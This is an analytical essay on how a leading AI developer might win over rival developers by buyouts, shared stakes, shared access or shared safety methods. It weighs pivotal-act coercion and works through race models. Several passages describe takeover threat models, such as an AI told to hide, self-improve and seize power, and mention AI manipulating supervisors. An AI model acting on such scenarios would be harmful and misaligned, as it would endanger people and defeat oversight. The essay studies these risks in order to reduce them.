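# Winning over rival AI developers by buyout, partnership and shared access

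## The danger from later AI developers, and three kinds of offer

An AI system is *aligned* if it reliably does what the people in charge of it intend, and keeps doing so once it is very capable. Those people, its *principals*, might be the leaders of a company or a government. Most research on AI safety concerns how to build an aligned system. But if one developer succeeds, the systems its competitors are training are still as dangerous as before. Any company, state or group that could build a comparably powerful AI afterwards is a *later developer*, and the first developer's success does not oblige later developers to be careful.

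The first developer's principals can try to stop the others by force. They can also try *co-option*, which means winning a rival's cooperation with an offer it is free to refuse. They might buy the rival or merge with it, let it use their safe system, or give it the methods that made the system safe. The leader usually makes the offer, but a follower can too, as in OpenAI's 2018 pledge to stop competing with a safety-minded rival and assist it. A developer that refuses an offer or never receives one is a *hold-out*.

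### Why one aligned AI may not be enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) argued in *AGI Ruin* that the chips that train AI are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so others will soon match the leading developer. He supposed that two years after the leader is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the big developers hold back together, they only delay this, unless progress in hardware and software stops worldwide. Building something safe but weak does not help either. His example is a sponge, which is very safe but does not prevent Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He does not derive these intervals, but his argument requires only that others eventually catch up and that one of them is careless.

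A careless later developer could build a system that pursues goals nobody chose. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd (2024) worried that even perfectly aligned AIs could be dangerous because of the people they obey. He expected the first very capable systems to follow their owners' orders, partly because obedience looks easier to build than good values, and partly because people who run AI projects like power and prefer their own values to the average of humanity's. If many owners have such systems, each must fear that another will tell its AI to hide, improve itself and take over. Herd likened this to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others although all would do better by cooperating. In his version, the players meet only once, their number keeps growing, and whoever attacks first probably wins.

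An aligned system may also become misaligned if it has to compete with powerful misaligned ones, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They fear that an apparent success would make companies and governments complacent.

All of this assumes that a safe AI cannot protect everyone from an unsafe one, but some alignment researchers think it could provide much of that protection. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano (2022) listed three ways aligned systems could help: advancing alignment research, demonstrating convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and using up the "free energy", the slack in the world that a hostile system might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. He thinks no single act has to be decisive.

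How far that would protect anyone depends on whether offence or defence has the advantage. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (2025) notes that offence has often won historically, because an attacker needs only one of the many weak points a defender must secure. Nobody yet knows which side powerful AI would favour, and the answer may differ between computer networks and engineered diseases. A few hold-outs are tolerable if defence has the advantage, but if offence does, an offer that nearly every developer accepts could still fail because of a single hold-out.

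### Force, and why principals may avoid it

The coercive alternative is usually called a *pivotal act*, though the term was originally broader. The entry *Pivotal act* in Arbital, an online reference work on alignment, defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. By late 2021, according to the entry, researchers were using the term for good events that secure a win or make one drastically more likely. Some of these events involve no coercion. In one example, an AI copies fifty human researchers into software and runs them ten thousand times faster, so they have time to work on alignment without rushing.

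Yudkowsky uses "pivotal act" more narrowly, to mean an act that prevents other people from building an unaligned AI that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs. He says he does not advocate this and chose it to convey roughly how much power a pivotal act would take. In arguments about rival developers, the term similarly means one decisive act, usually coercive, after which nobody else can build dangerous AI.

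Andrew Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, set out the case for force in order to reject it, having heard it, he wrote, from dozens of people. It has two premises:

1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches capable people at most intellectual work, could cause human extinction if its makers do not align it very carefully.
2. If the first group to build AGI makes it safe but lets other projects continue, one of those projects will probably build an unsafe one eventually.

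The conclusion is that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware. Critch accepted both premises, with the amendment that the world, not the group, lets the others continue, but he denied that the conclusion follows. He argued that well before it has AGI, a company will probably have developed other surprising capabilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who then help to regulate everybody. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he proposed spreading the change over many acts by many people and institutions. Offers to rivals are another way to accept the premises without the conclusion, although Critch mostly had regulation in mind.

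His broad notion of force includes hacking competitors and destroying their data, sending tiny robots to wreck AI hardware without directly hurting anyone, generating mass media campaigns to shut rivals down by legal means, and making threats. Threats are the boundary of co-option, because a rival isn't free to refuse a merger proposed by a developer that has first demonstrated a cyberweapon.

Principals might be reluctant to do all this partly because much of it is illegal. A reader who replied to Herd's essay observed that a pivotal act means breaking into other people's and other countries' computers and damaging property or even harming people. The reader added that the leading AI companies are generally law-abiding and that none had given any sign of planning such an act.

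Forcibly stopping rival projects also has a fair chance of failing. Herd reasoned that if AI improves fairly gradually, an early AGI could not do anything as clean as melting the world's chips from a distance. Its owners would have to sabotage existing projects by hacking them, then keep up elaborate surveillance to prevent new ones. A weak attempt could fail or escalate to nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues have similar doubts about states. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, and they think it unclear whether cyberattacks would work.

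Herd expected more ethical people to be more timid about risking mass destruction, which would mean that the least ethical actor moves first. Christiano noted that enough hard power to restrict powerful computers everywhere is also enough to dictate a new world order, so existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. Critch thought that even intending to use such power does harm, because staff leave and talk, and competitors who start to fear for their property and physical safety race harder.

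Herd wrote that the people in charge "may not have the chutzpah to even try such a thing". This is a prediction about how people will behave in a position nobody has yet held, and he revised it after discussion with readers. In a later edit, he wrote that the first groups to control AGI will probably attempt a pivotal act before the technology spreads, even if it is risky. He had already allowed that a government would be more likely to act than a company.

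There is evidence for the revised view. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) mentions many historical examples of nations sabotaging rivals' military technology. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) treat sabotage between states as the default, with methods escalating from espionage to covert tampering to open hostilities. Rendall and colleagues have doubts, but they point out that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state might do so again if it saw a rival about to gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint* that opinions on the likelihood of preventive war over AI vary enormously.

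Much of this literature, however, is about lagging states attacking the leader. There are few precedents for whether a leader would attack its followers, and they are mixed. As the reader who replied to Herd pointed out, the United States had the atomic bomb first and did not stop the Soviet Union from building one. But Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. A leading company therefore seems more likely to hold back than a leading government, and a government seems more likely to hold back against a strong rival than a weak one. A leader that fears attack from a follower also has a reason to make offers, because a rival that expects a share of the benefits has less reason to strike.

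### What each offer changes

A buyout puts two developers under one decision-maker and removes the pressure each put on the other to hurry. The technical work may carry on exactly as before, so the world gains only if the buyer is the more careful of the two, or if it slows down once it no longer has to win. The seller's engineers keep what they know, and some may leave to start another company. Not every later developer can be bought. A company's shareholders may accept a good price, but a national AI programme has no owner to pay. Partnerships and cross-holdings of shares are milder versions of a buyout, in which both decision-makers remain and each has a stake in the other's success.

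Shared access means letting a rival use the system, usually through an interface, while its developer keeps the model. This gives the rival less reason to build its own. Keeping the model back is also safer because, as another reader of Herd's essay remarked, anyone who has an openly published model can easily strip out its good behaviour without losing much capability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as one inducement for countries to join. Rented AI may well be enough for a developer that wants to sell services or cure diseases, but it is much less useful to one that wants military strength or independence, because somebody else can switch it off.

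That worry is about credibility, and it grows with the leader's advantage. Patell and Guest analyse a related promise, by the United States, not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, and find two weaknesses in it. The gains from breaking the promise could become so large that no ordinary penalty, such as a damaged reputation, would outweigh them. And the people who made it may be replaced, or may change their minds once they hold overwhelming power. A promise of continued access has both weaknesses, so a rival has reason to accept the access but keep its own programme running as insurance. They think the problem shrinks under realistic uncertainty, because a rival needs less reassurance if it is unsure whether the leader will ever gain such an advantage, or expects any advantage to be temporary.

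Timing matters for the same reason. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that two countries could agree to share the benefits of superintelligence while neither knows who will win. If a country has a 20% chance of ending up with everything, a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources gives it the same share on average. Most governments would prefer the guarantee, because dropping from 20% to nothing would hurt them far more than rising from 20% to everything would help them. Once one side has won, it no longer has this incentive to share, and an offer from the owner of the first aligned AI by definition comes late.

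Sharing a *safety method*, a technique of training, testing or monitoring that makes an AI less likely to cause harm, makes the rival's own system less dangerous. This is probably the easiest offer to accept, because the rival keeps its independence and its product, and nobody wants an AI that disobeys its owner. A rival may still refuse because the method could slow its system down or delay its release, a burden known as the *alignment tax*, or because its principals do not think there is a problem to solve. Yudkowsky complained in 2022 that people who openly disdained talk of AGI safety were leading some of the large, well-equipped laboratories. Even if the rival accepts, a method that makes an AI obey its principals will make the rival's AI obey the rival. Sharing it therefore reduces the danger that Yudkowsky described but does little about the one Herd described, since a ruthless government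 could gladly accept the method and use it to make its AI a more dependable weapon.

### How to judge an offer

The developers most willing to accept any of these offers are probably those already worried about the danger. Voluntary restraint has the same problem, according to the proposed international agreement, because if only cautious actors stop, others will carry on towards superintelligence. Under the agreement, the United States and China would therefore bring other developers in or suppress their work. Herd similarly hoped that the first owners of AGI would declare a global moratorium, share the benefits widely to win other governments over, and enforce the ban with as little force as possible. Both plans combine an offer with coercion for those who refuse it, so if either worked, it would be hard to know how much the offer had contributed.

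To judge a real case, we therefore need to know who offered what to whom, who accepted, who refused, and whether those who accepted then stopped or changed what they were building. Acceptance alone proves little, because a laboratory can change owners and go on training the same model, rent a stronger system and use it to speed up development of its own, or adopt a safety test and release a model that fails it. Even if a developer stops, it may have been about to run out of money anyway, in which case the offer removed a danger that was already fading. Refusals are harder to trace than acceptances because companies announce their deals but seldom their failed approaches, and a developer that nobody approached leaves no record of a refusal.

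## A leading lab that makes deals: Karnofsky's scenario and its critics

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described what a careful AI company should do about its competitors if it were in the lead. In his scenario, transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, arrives soon, in a world otherwise like today's. The leading company is called Magma, a name he took from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Magma could build transformative AI within a year. It has more than six months but less than two years to make it safe before anyone else has much chance of deploying something comparable.

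Karnofsky's scenario pairs Magma with a monitoring agency called IAIA (International AI Agency), which could be anything from a private nonprofit to a body backed by a treaty. IAIA tracks every project that might produce transformative AI and censures dangerous ones or shuts them down. Karnofsky mostly pictures it relying on its reputation, with governments following its recommendations because it employs excellent people and argues well. He assumes that Magma and IAIA are competent and well-meaning and that they trust each other, which he admits is rosy.

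Magma faces what Karnofsky calls *action risk* and *inaction risk*. Action risk is the risk that Magma could cause a catastrophe by deploying a system it wrongly believes to be aligned. Inaction risk is the risk that a less careful developer could deploy a dangerous system if Magma holds back. A deal with a rival can reduce both, because a company that isn't afraid of being overtaken has more time to test its system.

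### Deals before the safe system exists

Karnofsky divides the scenario into three phases. The first lasts until Magma has an AI that is both transformative and reliably aligned. During this phase, he wants Magma to explore deals with other companies, from agreements to share information up to mergers and acquisitions. He lists four benefits:

1. The companies can collaborate and share information more freely.
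2. Magma can put alignment first, with less worry that others are rushing ahead.
3. Rivals have a reason to cooperate, for example because they own shares in Magma.
4. Magma gets more done, both in alignment research and in staying ahead of everyone else.

Shares give a rival the clearest reason to agree. If Magma's success makes its competitors richer, they lose less by coming second, and researchers have tried to measure this effect with formal race models. But this works only on people who mainly want money. One reader of the scenario doubted that fear of the other side's plans explains much of why labs race. The reader thought that DeepMind and OpenAI don't know what they would do with great power in the long run, so neither can be confident that it would use that power better than the other. The remaining motives seemed psychological to the reader, and perhaps easy to outweigh. The reader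 conceded that a lab that sees no safety problem won't slow down for safety, whatever the terms.

Magma's ability to stay ahead benefits the world only if Magma is the more careful company. Karnofsky can assume this in his scenario, but a rival deciding whether to sell cannot, and most labs probably believe they are the careful one.

Karnofsky expects deals to become easier once Magma is clearly likely to lead, because his impression in 2022 was that companies had radically different estimates of who would matter in the long run. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think countries will share most readily while nobody knows who will win. Both could be right, since knowing who is ahead gives followers more reason to sell but gives the leader less reason to pay. If so, the best time for a deal may be short, lasting from when rivals concede that Magma is winning until Magma's owners decide they no longer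 need the rivals.

IAIA can offer companies its endorsement, which might help them recruit talented people and get preference from suppliers of computing power. It can also look for bargains between particular developers and for technology that would make those bargains possible. Karnofsky's example is a chip that lets outsiders monitor how its owner uses it, or even switch it off. Two developers could give each other access to these controls, somewhat as countries allowed each other's surveillance flights under the Treaty on Open Skies. They could then verify a promise to slow down without having to trust each other.

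Two readers who extended the scenario suggested that the leading labs should agree in advance to deploy whichever AI turns out to be best aligned, whoever built it. They reasoned that alignment depends partly on luck, so the lab that spends most on safety will not always have the safest system. Suppose one firm has a 10% chance of producing a well-aligned AI and a second firm has a 4% chance. The first firm's system will usually not be well aligned, and tests will often show this, so in more than half of cases the firm's confidence in its own system will fall below 4%. It would then rather let the second firm try. The agreement helps only if the firm's leaders are willing to give up the prestige of going first, which the two readers thought would be hard. One of them gave Magma a 25% chance of avoiding a catastrophe caused by AI, and the other gave it 56%, even with its good intentions and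 its lead.

### What to share, and with whom

Karnofsky wants Magma to be selective about what it shares with other developers. It should guard the weights (the numbers that training produces) of a powerful unaligned model, because a careless developer who obtained them could run the model with little further work. It can give almost anyone advice about where misalignment comes from or how to close a security hole, since this might lead even careless developers to change how they train their systems. He also wants Magma to publish evidence of danger, such as demonstrations of AI systems manipulating their supervisors, and to offer briefings and training.

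A lot of useful information is also risky to spread. Evidence that AI is becoming dangerous is also evidence that it is becoming powerful, and a technique for controlling a model's behavior may help someone build a stronger one. Karnofsky suggests that Magma and IAIA sometimes share this dual-use information with cautious labs and keep it from the public. Labs would have to prepare for this with legal arrangements for confiding in trusted competitors and internal rules about who is told of exciting new capabilities. He leaves open how to decide which labs count as cautious.

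This policy gives the most help to the developers who need it least, while reckless developers receive only what is safe to tell everyone. That may still be right, because reckless developers could do more harm than good with the information that the others receive. The policy also requires the recipients to keep secrets. Yudkowsky worried in 2021 that if all 150 people at a single company know an idea, some of them will discuss it with outsiders over a beer. Sharing ideas among several companies would presumably lead to more leaks.

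### Rolling out the safe system

The second phase begins when Magma has a powerful AI that it can trust, but less careful developers may still deploy untrustworthy ones. Magma continues to offer deals and methods, and can now also use its system to limit the damage others could do. The system can find and patch vulnerabilities before a hostile AI exploits them, look for signs of misaligned AI in the data Magma holds, and develop cheaper alignment techniques for everyone. IAIA could then require any system above a certain capability to do at least as well on alignment tests as it would if its developers had used the best available techniques.

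Magma can also sell its AI throughout the economy. If customers already have a safe and capable product, the makers of an unsafe one will struggle to earn money, and an unsafe AI trying to acquire resources might struggle too. Karnofsky suggests that Magma might sell some products only to states that comply with a wider system of regulation, for example by letting IAIA monitor AI projects on their territory and potentially shut them down. A government that wanted the products would have to act against its own reckless developers, including those who would refuse any offer from Magma.

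Overall, Karnofsky hopes that cautious developers release safe systems first, and that wide use of these systems brings in money and other resources that the developers use to build the next generation before anyone else can. He gives three reasons why this might fail. Alignment techniques that work at first may stop working on more advanced systems. Attack may be so much easier than defence that dangerous systems do catastrophic damage even when safe systems have several times their resources. Reckless developers may also spend more and pull ahead.

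Magma has to stay near the front to make such offers, which is itself a form of racing. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, a later plan for a responsible developer also called Magma, advises the company to advance its AI at roughly full speed, with almost no delay for safety, until AI has made AI research more than about three times faster. Slowing down seems likely to be worthwhile only some time after that. The plan argues that early systems are not very dangerous and that a company with weak systems can do little about anyone else's. But rivals would not be able to tell Magma from any other company going as fast as it can.

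If offers and defences are not enough, Karnofsky turns to what he calls "drastic measures". IAIA would recommend that governments suppress dangerous AI projects by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and credible threats of military action. He warns that whoever approaches a government must know it well, because it may decide instead that it needs to deploy the most advanced AI before its rivals do. As a last resort, Magma and IAIA might even advocate deploying a system with a real risk of catastrophic misalignment, if others would otherwise deploy something worse.

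In the third phase, misaligned AI is no longer a serious threat anywhere. People may still use aligned AI to seize power, and several states might try to rule the world permanently. Karnofsky thinks IAIA might then broker a compromise in which different parties govern different regions. This is close to the danger Herd described, and Karnofsky says comparatively little about how to prevent it.

### Why offers may reach only the willing

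Karnofsky compares AI developers' situation to a race through a minefield in which any mine could endanger all the racers. A deal can slow down developers who already worry about the danger, but the others will keep going.

In a September 2021 online chat with Yudkowsky, an anonymous participant suggested that nobody really wants an unaligned AI, and that rival developers want the benefits of automated intelligence, so someone who already has an aligned system could remove their reason to build an unaligned one by providing those benefits. Yudkowsky replied that many developers would be eager to build an AI that is unaligned, because they think it would be exciting or profitable and do not expect it to destroy the world. He guessed that DeepMind would develop the technology first and another company about a year later. If that company were Anthropic, he could imagine it holding back too.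 But after two more years the technology would start to reach Facebook's laboratory, hobbyists, and intelligence agencies stealing code from one another.

Magma could make Facebook an offer, though Facebook might refuse. But Magma probably would not know that the hobbyist existed, and an agency that has already stolen the code has little reason to pay for access to it.

Yudkowsky still saw some value in deals. He thought that some of the leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic would rather coordinate than destroy the world, and he urged anyone who felt the same to consider joining whoever was ahead. Even if a careless developer ended the world a year later, he wrote, a year's delay would be better than none. On this view, a deal gains time, and its value depends on whether people use that time to solve alignment or stop the remaining developers.

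A safe AI might be able to stop them, but Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, doubted it. According to an abstract of the essay, good AIs would often fail to defend against bad ones because attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust the good AIs enough to let them act, and the defenders may lack resources. Better cybersecurity, global coordination and a more resilient society seem unlikely to make up for this. Extreme options might work, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI or relying on a friendly AI that its makers can no longer correct, but the abstract describes these as unlikely too, partly because responsible people would be reluctant to use AI so aggressively.

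Herd reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* He supposed that the owner of an AGI could tell it to build hidden factories, underground or far from Earth if necessary, and to improve itself there until it could attack successfully. A developer could do this in secret while publicly accepting Magma's offer. Herd also cited Eli Tyre, who argued that a pre-emptive act becomes necessary if future conflict favours the attacker or the more intelligent side, and the decisive weapons are cheap or easy to develop quietly. Tyre thought these conditions likely because of adverse selection, presumably meaning that attackers will look for weapons with these properties.

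### The arithmetic of refusals

A made-up example shows how much it matters who refuses. Suppose ten developers could each cause a global catastrophe. Seven are cautious and carry a 2% risk each, while three are reckless and carry 15% each. If the risks are independent, the chance that none of them causes a catastrophe is

0.98⁷ × 0.85³ ≈ 0.868 × 0.614 ≈ 0.533,

so the total risk is about 47%.

If Magma wins over all seven cautious developers and their risk falls to zero, the three reckless ones still leave a risk of 1 − 0.614, or about 39%. More than four-fifths of the original risk therefore remains, even though seven of the ten developers have accepted.

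If the same 47% had been spread evenly, each of the ten would have carried about 6%, and winning over any seven would have left about 17%. Seven acceptances therefore reduce the risk by almost 30 percentage points when it is spread evenly, compared with 8 in the uneven case.

Persuading one reckless developer while all seven cautious ones refuse would leave a total risk of about 37%, slightly better than winning over all seven. Partly reducing every developer's risk can also work better than fully winning over only the willing ones. If Magma published a safety method that halved the risk from each of the ten developers, the total would fall to about 26%. This favours methods cheap enough that even reckless companies adopt them.

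These figures come from multiplying the chances of survival, which assumes that one developer's failure is no evidence about anyone else's. But developers train their systems in similar ways, so if alignment turns out to be harder than expected, several of them will probably fail for the same reason. At one extreme, the reckless developers would all fail together, and a cautious one would fail only when they did. The total risk would then be only 15%, and winning over the cautious developers would not reduce it. At the other extreme, no two developers would ever fail in the same future, and the total risk would be the sum of their individual risks.

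| How the developers' failures are related | Total risk with no deals | Risk after all seven cautious developers accept |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 47% | 39% |
| As closely linked as possible | 15% | 15% |
| Never two in the same future | 59% | 45% |

Since shared causes of failure are likely, independence probably overstates both the total danger and the benefit of winning over the cautious developers.

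The example also assumes that a deal with some developers leaves the risk from the others unchanged. But if seven companies stopped competing, some of their customers, investors and engineers would go to the reckless three. If that raised the risk each of the three posed from 15% to more than about 19%, the world would be worse off than with no deal. On the other hand, the seven might pool their resources to defend everyone. If they halved the risk from each reckless developer, the total risk would fall to about 21%.

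### Whether the cautious can contain the rest

Christiano is more hopeful than Yudkowsky about this kind of defence, because he expects AI to improve gradually. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he argued that before any AI can overwhelm humanity with exotic technology, earlier systems will either have killed people in more boring ways or have radically advanced human research. A reckless developer's AI would therefore face a world in which other people already had AI nearly as strong, along with whatever defences that AI had helped them build. Christiano also thinks that checking research is much easier than producing it, so people could safely use AI to speed up alignment research before AI becomes catastrophically dangerous.

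The law may restrict such defences. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an AI that obeys law-abiding owners must also stay within the law, because they are liable for what it does. It could patch its customers' computers but not break into a reckless company's data centre to stop a training run. Breaking the law might also turn the public against the AI, more so the more powerful it was. Magma would need governments to authorise more aggressive measures, which is one reason Karnofsky gives IAIA such a large role.

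Magma also has to sell its safe systems where they would matter most. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* suggests seeking military contracts and building AI advisers for members of government. One reader thought it would be hard to win market share in high-risk fields such as software for electricity grids.

A small number of hold-outs might be tolerable even without a strong defence. After discussing his essay with readers, Herd wrote that humanity could probably survive a handful of superintelligent AIs owned by a few governments, though not indefinitely unless the AIs devised new ways to cooperate. He compared this to nuclear deterrence, which has held so far with only nine nuclear powers. If he is right, a deal that leaves fewer independent developers has some value even when the most dangerous ones refuse it, because fewer owners can coordinate more easily. This benefit does not appear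 in the ten-developer example.

A reader found a tension in Herd's argument. If the first AI to attack can win, the reader said, a well-meaning leader could use the same advantage to stop everyone else. If the leader's advantage is too small for that, a hold-out who attacks first should not be able to win permanently either. Herd agreed that the same capabilities would serve both purposes but replied that decent leaders would be slower to use them. Superior capability alone would therefore not protect Magma. Its leaders would also have to decide in advance what they were willing to do with it.

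The other hope is that evidence of danger will persuade hold-outs to cooperate. Christiano listed convincing demonstrations among the ways that aligned AI could help, but he was not confident that people would respond well. In the same essay he agreed with Yudkowsky that there may be no strong consensus about the danger until AI already poses a serious risk each year, and that the world might respond unproductively even if there were one. In 2019 he had put the chance of humanity rising to such a challenge at about 50%, but the COVID-19 pandemic made him less confident. He also expects that companies will be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure may never force a reckless developer to reconsider.

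A company could make its warning more credible by giving up its place in the race. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* discusses this as "self-destruction", which would also free Magma's resources for safety work. The paper favours this mainly for a company that has already fallen behind. One reader, however, thought other labs would ignore a company that shut down when it was not in the lead. The reader gave perhaps a 15% chance that the most important developers would listen even if OpenAI, then in the lead, announced that its AI had done something extremely dangerous, shut down and asked other labs to stop training large models. In that case, the reader also expected governments to try to steal the model as fast as they could.

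The participants do not seem to have moved much closer to agreement since. In a 2025 comment on *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, Herd still recommended Byrnes's essay, especially on the risk he considered greatest, that AI could set off the world's existing nuclear weapons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, now campaigns for a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence. The treaty would bind every hold-out by law, but its supporters must first persuade people who are free to refuse. In the discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, one commenter defended Yudkowsky's earlier claim that restraint by the powerful only delays the danger, because somebody in a small country with enough chips will eventually be able to build AGI, but added that a treaty would help drastically. Another thought the campaign would struggle until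 more technical experts agreed that a global halt was better than doing their best at alignment.

Christiano may now expect less time for defences to spread. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Another commenter in the 2026 discussion said Christiano had recently put the probability of this at only 40%. That figure is second-hand, and the definition is demanding, since an economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. But if the change is faster than that, Magma may have to sell its safe system to most of the world within months, while every hold-out is also improving faster than before.

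## What race models say about mergers, shared stakes and shared safety

Formal models of AI races can show how much Karnofsky's idea of giving rivals shares in the leading company might reduce the danger. Their numbers are only illustrations, since nobody can measure how much a laboratory dislikes losing. The models are more useful for finding out which assumptions must hold for a merger, a stake or a shared safety method to help.

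### A leader with a rival close behind

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that later work has extended. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which reflects its talent and resources, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the winner's AI can cause the disaster.

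Each team values a disaster at 0 and its own success at 1. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity* towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows the others' capabilities. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety slightly below *s* − lead. The runner-up would then win and expect a payoff of about *s* − lead. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the runner-up expects (1 − *e*)*s*. It is therefore content to stay behind as long as

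(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − lead, which simplifies to *s* ≤ lead ÷ *e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing first place, so it sets its safety *s* to its lead divided by the enmity *e*, or to 1 if the lead is larger than *e*. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%.

### Giving the runner-up a stake

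If a stake in the leader's success lowers the runner-up's enmity to 0.5, the leader can raise its safety to 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The formula includes only the runner-up's enmity, so the runner-up has to own the stake. If the leader bought shares in the runner-up instead, the leader's safety would stay at 0.3.

It is less clear that the leader would offer a stake. Suppose the prize is money and the leader gives away half of it. Before the deal, the leader expects 0.3 of the prize. Afterwards, it has a 60% chance of keeping half, which is also worth 0.3. The same is true of any stake up to the one that brings full safety, because the gain in safety exactly offsets the share given away. The runner-up gets the whole financial benefit, so a leader that cares only about profit has no reason to offer a stake. But a leader that also cares about the harm a disaster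 would do to everyone else has a good reason to.

Armstrong and colleagues gave all the teams the same enmity and mentioned in a footnote that it could vary. The model is easy to extend in this way. The leader now has to keep its safety below lead ÷ *e* for every rival, so the lowest of these numbers is the limit. Suppose a second rival is 0.4 behind the leader, has an enmity of 1, and refuses a stake. The runner-up's stake would allow a safety of 0.6, but the second rival would overtake the leader if the leader's safety rose above 0.4 ÷ 1 = 0.4. The second rival's refusal therefore removes two-thirds of the improvement. The leader could have reached 0.4 by giving the runner-up only a quarter of the prize, so the rest of the stake adds no safety.

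### Buying the runner-up

If the leader buys the runner-up outright, its lead becomes its distance from the next rival. In the same example, this raises the leader's safety from 0.3 to 0.4, as the stake did. If the next rival had been only 0.31 behind, the purchase would have barely raised the leader's safety. The leader does better if it can also use what it bought. If the runner-up's engineers add 0.1 to the leader's capability, its lead grows to 0.5 and it can raise its safety to 0.5.

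In this model, buying only the second rival would not improve safety, because the independent runner-up would still limit the leader to 0.3. This implies that money spent on developers far behind is wasted.

Armstrong and colleagues also averaged the risk over all possible leads, letting each team draw its capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A higher µ means that skill matters more and skimping on safety matters less. If µ is 1 and the teams know one another's capabilities, their formula gives these risks of disaster:

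| Number of teams | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 67% |
| 4 | 80% | 61% |
| 3 | 75% | 53% |
| 2 | 67% | 42% |

Merging five teams into two reduces the risk by about as much as halving everyone's enmity. A single merger among five bitter rivals reduces it by only 3 percentage points. In these calculations, a merged team is on average no more capable than either of its parts.

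Mergers can increase the risk if each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ at 4, the risk is 4.0% with five teams and 4.7% with two. Armstrong and colleagues still thought that encouraging groups to merge was the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. They also thought that merging into joint projects and sharing technology could reduce enmity.

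The model's most important assumption for the problem of later developers is that the race ends when somebody wins. According to an article in Lawfare, which covers national security law, AI competition has no finish line. Rivals copy and reverse-engineer the leader's work or train their own models on its outputs, so racing ahead often speeds them up. If the losers keep going, each will eventually build its own AI with its own level of safety. Buying a developer far behind the leader, which is worthless in the model, could then matter a great deal.

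### Pledging the prize instead of sharing it

A company can also make losing less painful for its rivals by promising to give its winnings away. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a *windfall clause*, a commitment by AI companies to donate a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added the clause to Armstrong's model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* to find out when companies would want to sign it.

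The result depends on how much the companies like the causes. Bova and colleagues measure this by *donation enmity*, which is 0 if a company values a donation as much as keeping the money and 1 if it thinks the donation is as bad as a disaster. If every company pledges a fraction τ of the prize and has a donation enmity of *d*, the clause multiplies the enmity between them by

(1 − τ) ÷ (1 − τ*d*).

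The leader in the earlier example has a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1. If *d* is 0.4 and all the companies pledge half of the prize, enmity falls to 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 and the leader's safety rises to 0.48. If they pledge about 80%, its safety reaches 1.

Unlike the stake, the larger pledge also benefits the leader. The leader values its winnings at only 0.68 after the pledge, but it is certain to get them, whereas before it had a 30% chance of getting 1. This works because the leader still values a donation at 60% of the money, while it gets no value from shares that it hands to a rival. Bova and colleagues found that companies gain most from signing when the race is most dangerous.

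A leader far enough ahead to be fully safe gains nothing from signing the pledge, which costs it money and makes it no safer. When the lead is smaller, companies that know who is ahead are often more willing to sign than those that do not, although strong enmity can reverse this. This partly supports Karnofsky, who expected deals to become easier once the leader was clear, against MacAskill and Moorhouse, who expected the opposite.

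In the version that Bova and colleagues analyse, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a single hold-out cancels it. They chose this rule because each company would otherwise prefer to let the others pledge. But under their payoffs, if the leader alone pledged half of the prize, the runner-up would value the leader's victory at 0.3 instead of 0. The leader's safety would rise to 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43, which is most of the way to 0.48, and the leader would still come out slightly ahead. Such a pledge can influence a hold-out without its consent if the hold-out likes the causes and believes the promise. A rival that wants military superiority probably won't care about the causes. It may not believe the promise either, since O'Keefe and colleagues worried that a company with a windfall that large could gain the power to disrupt legal proceedings.

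### Fewer laboratories

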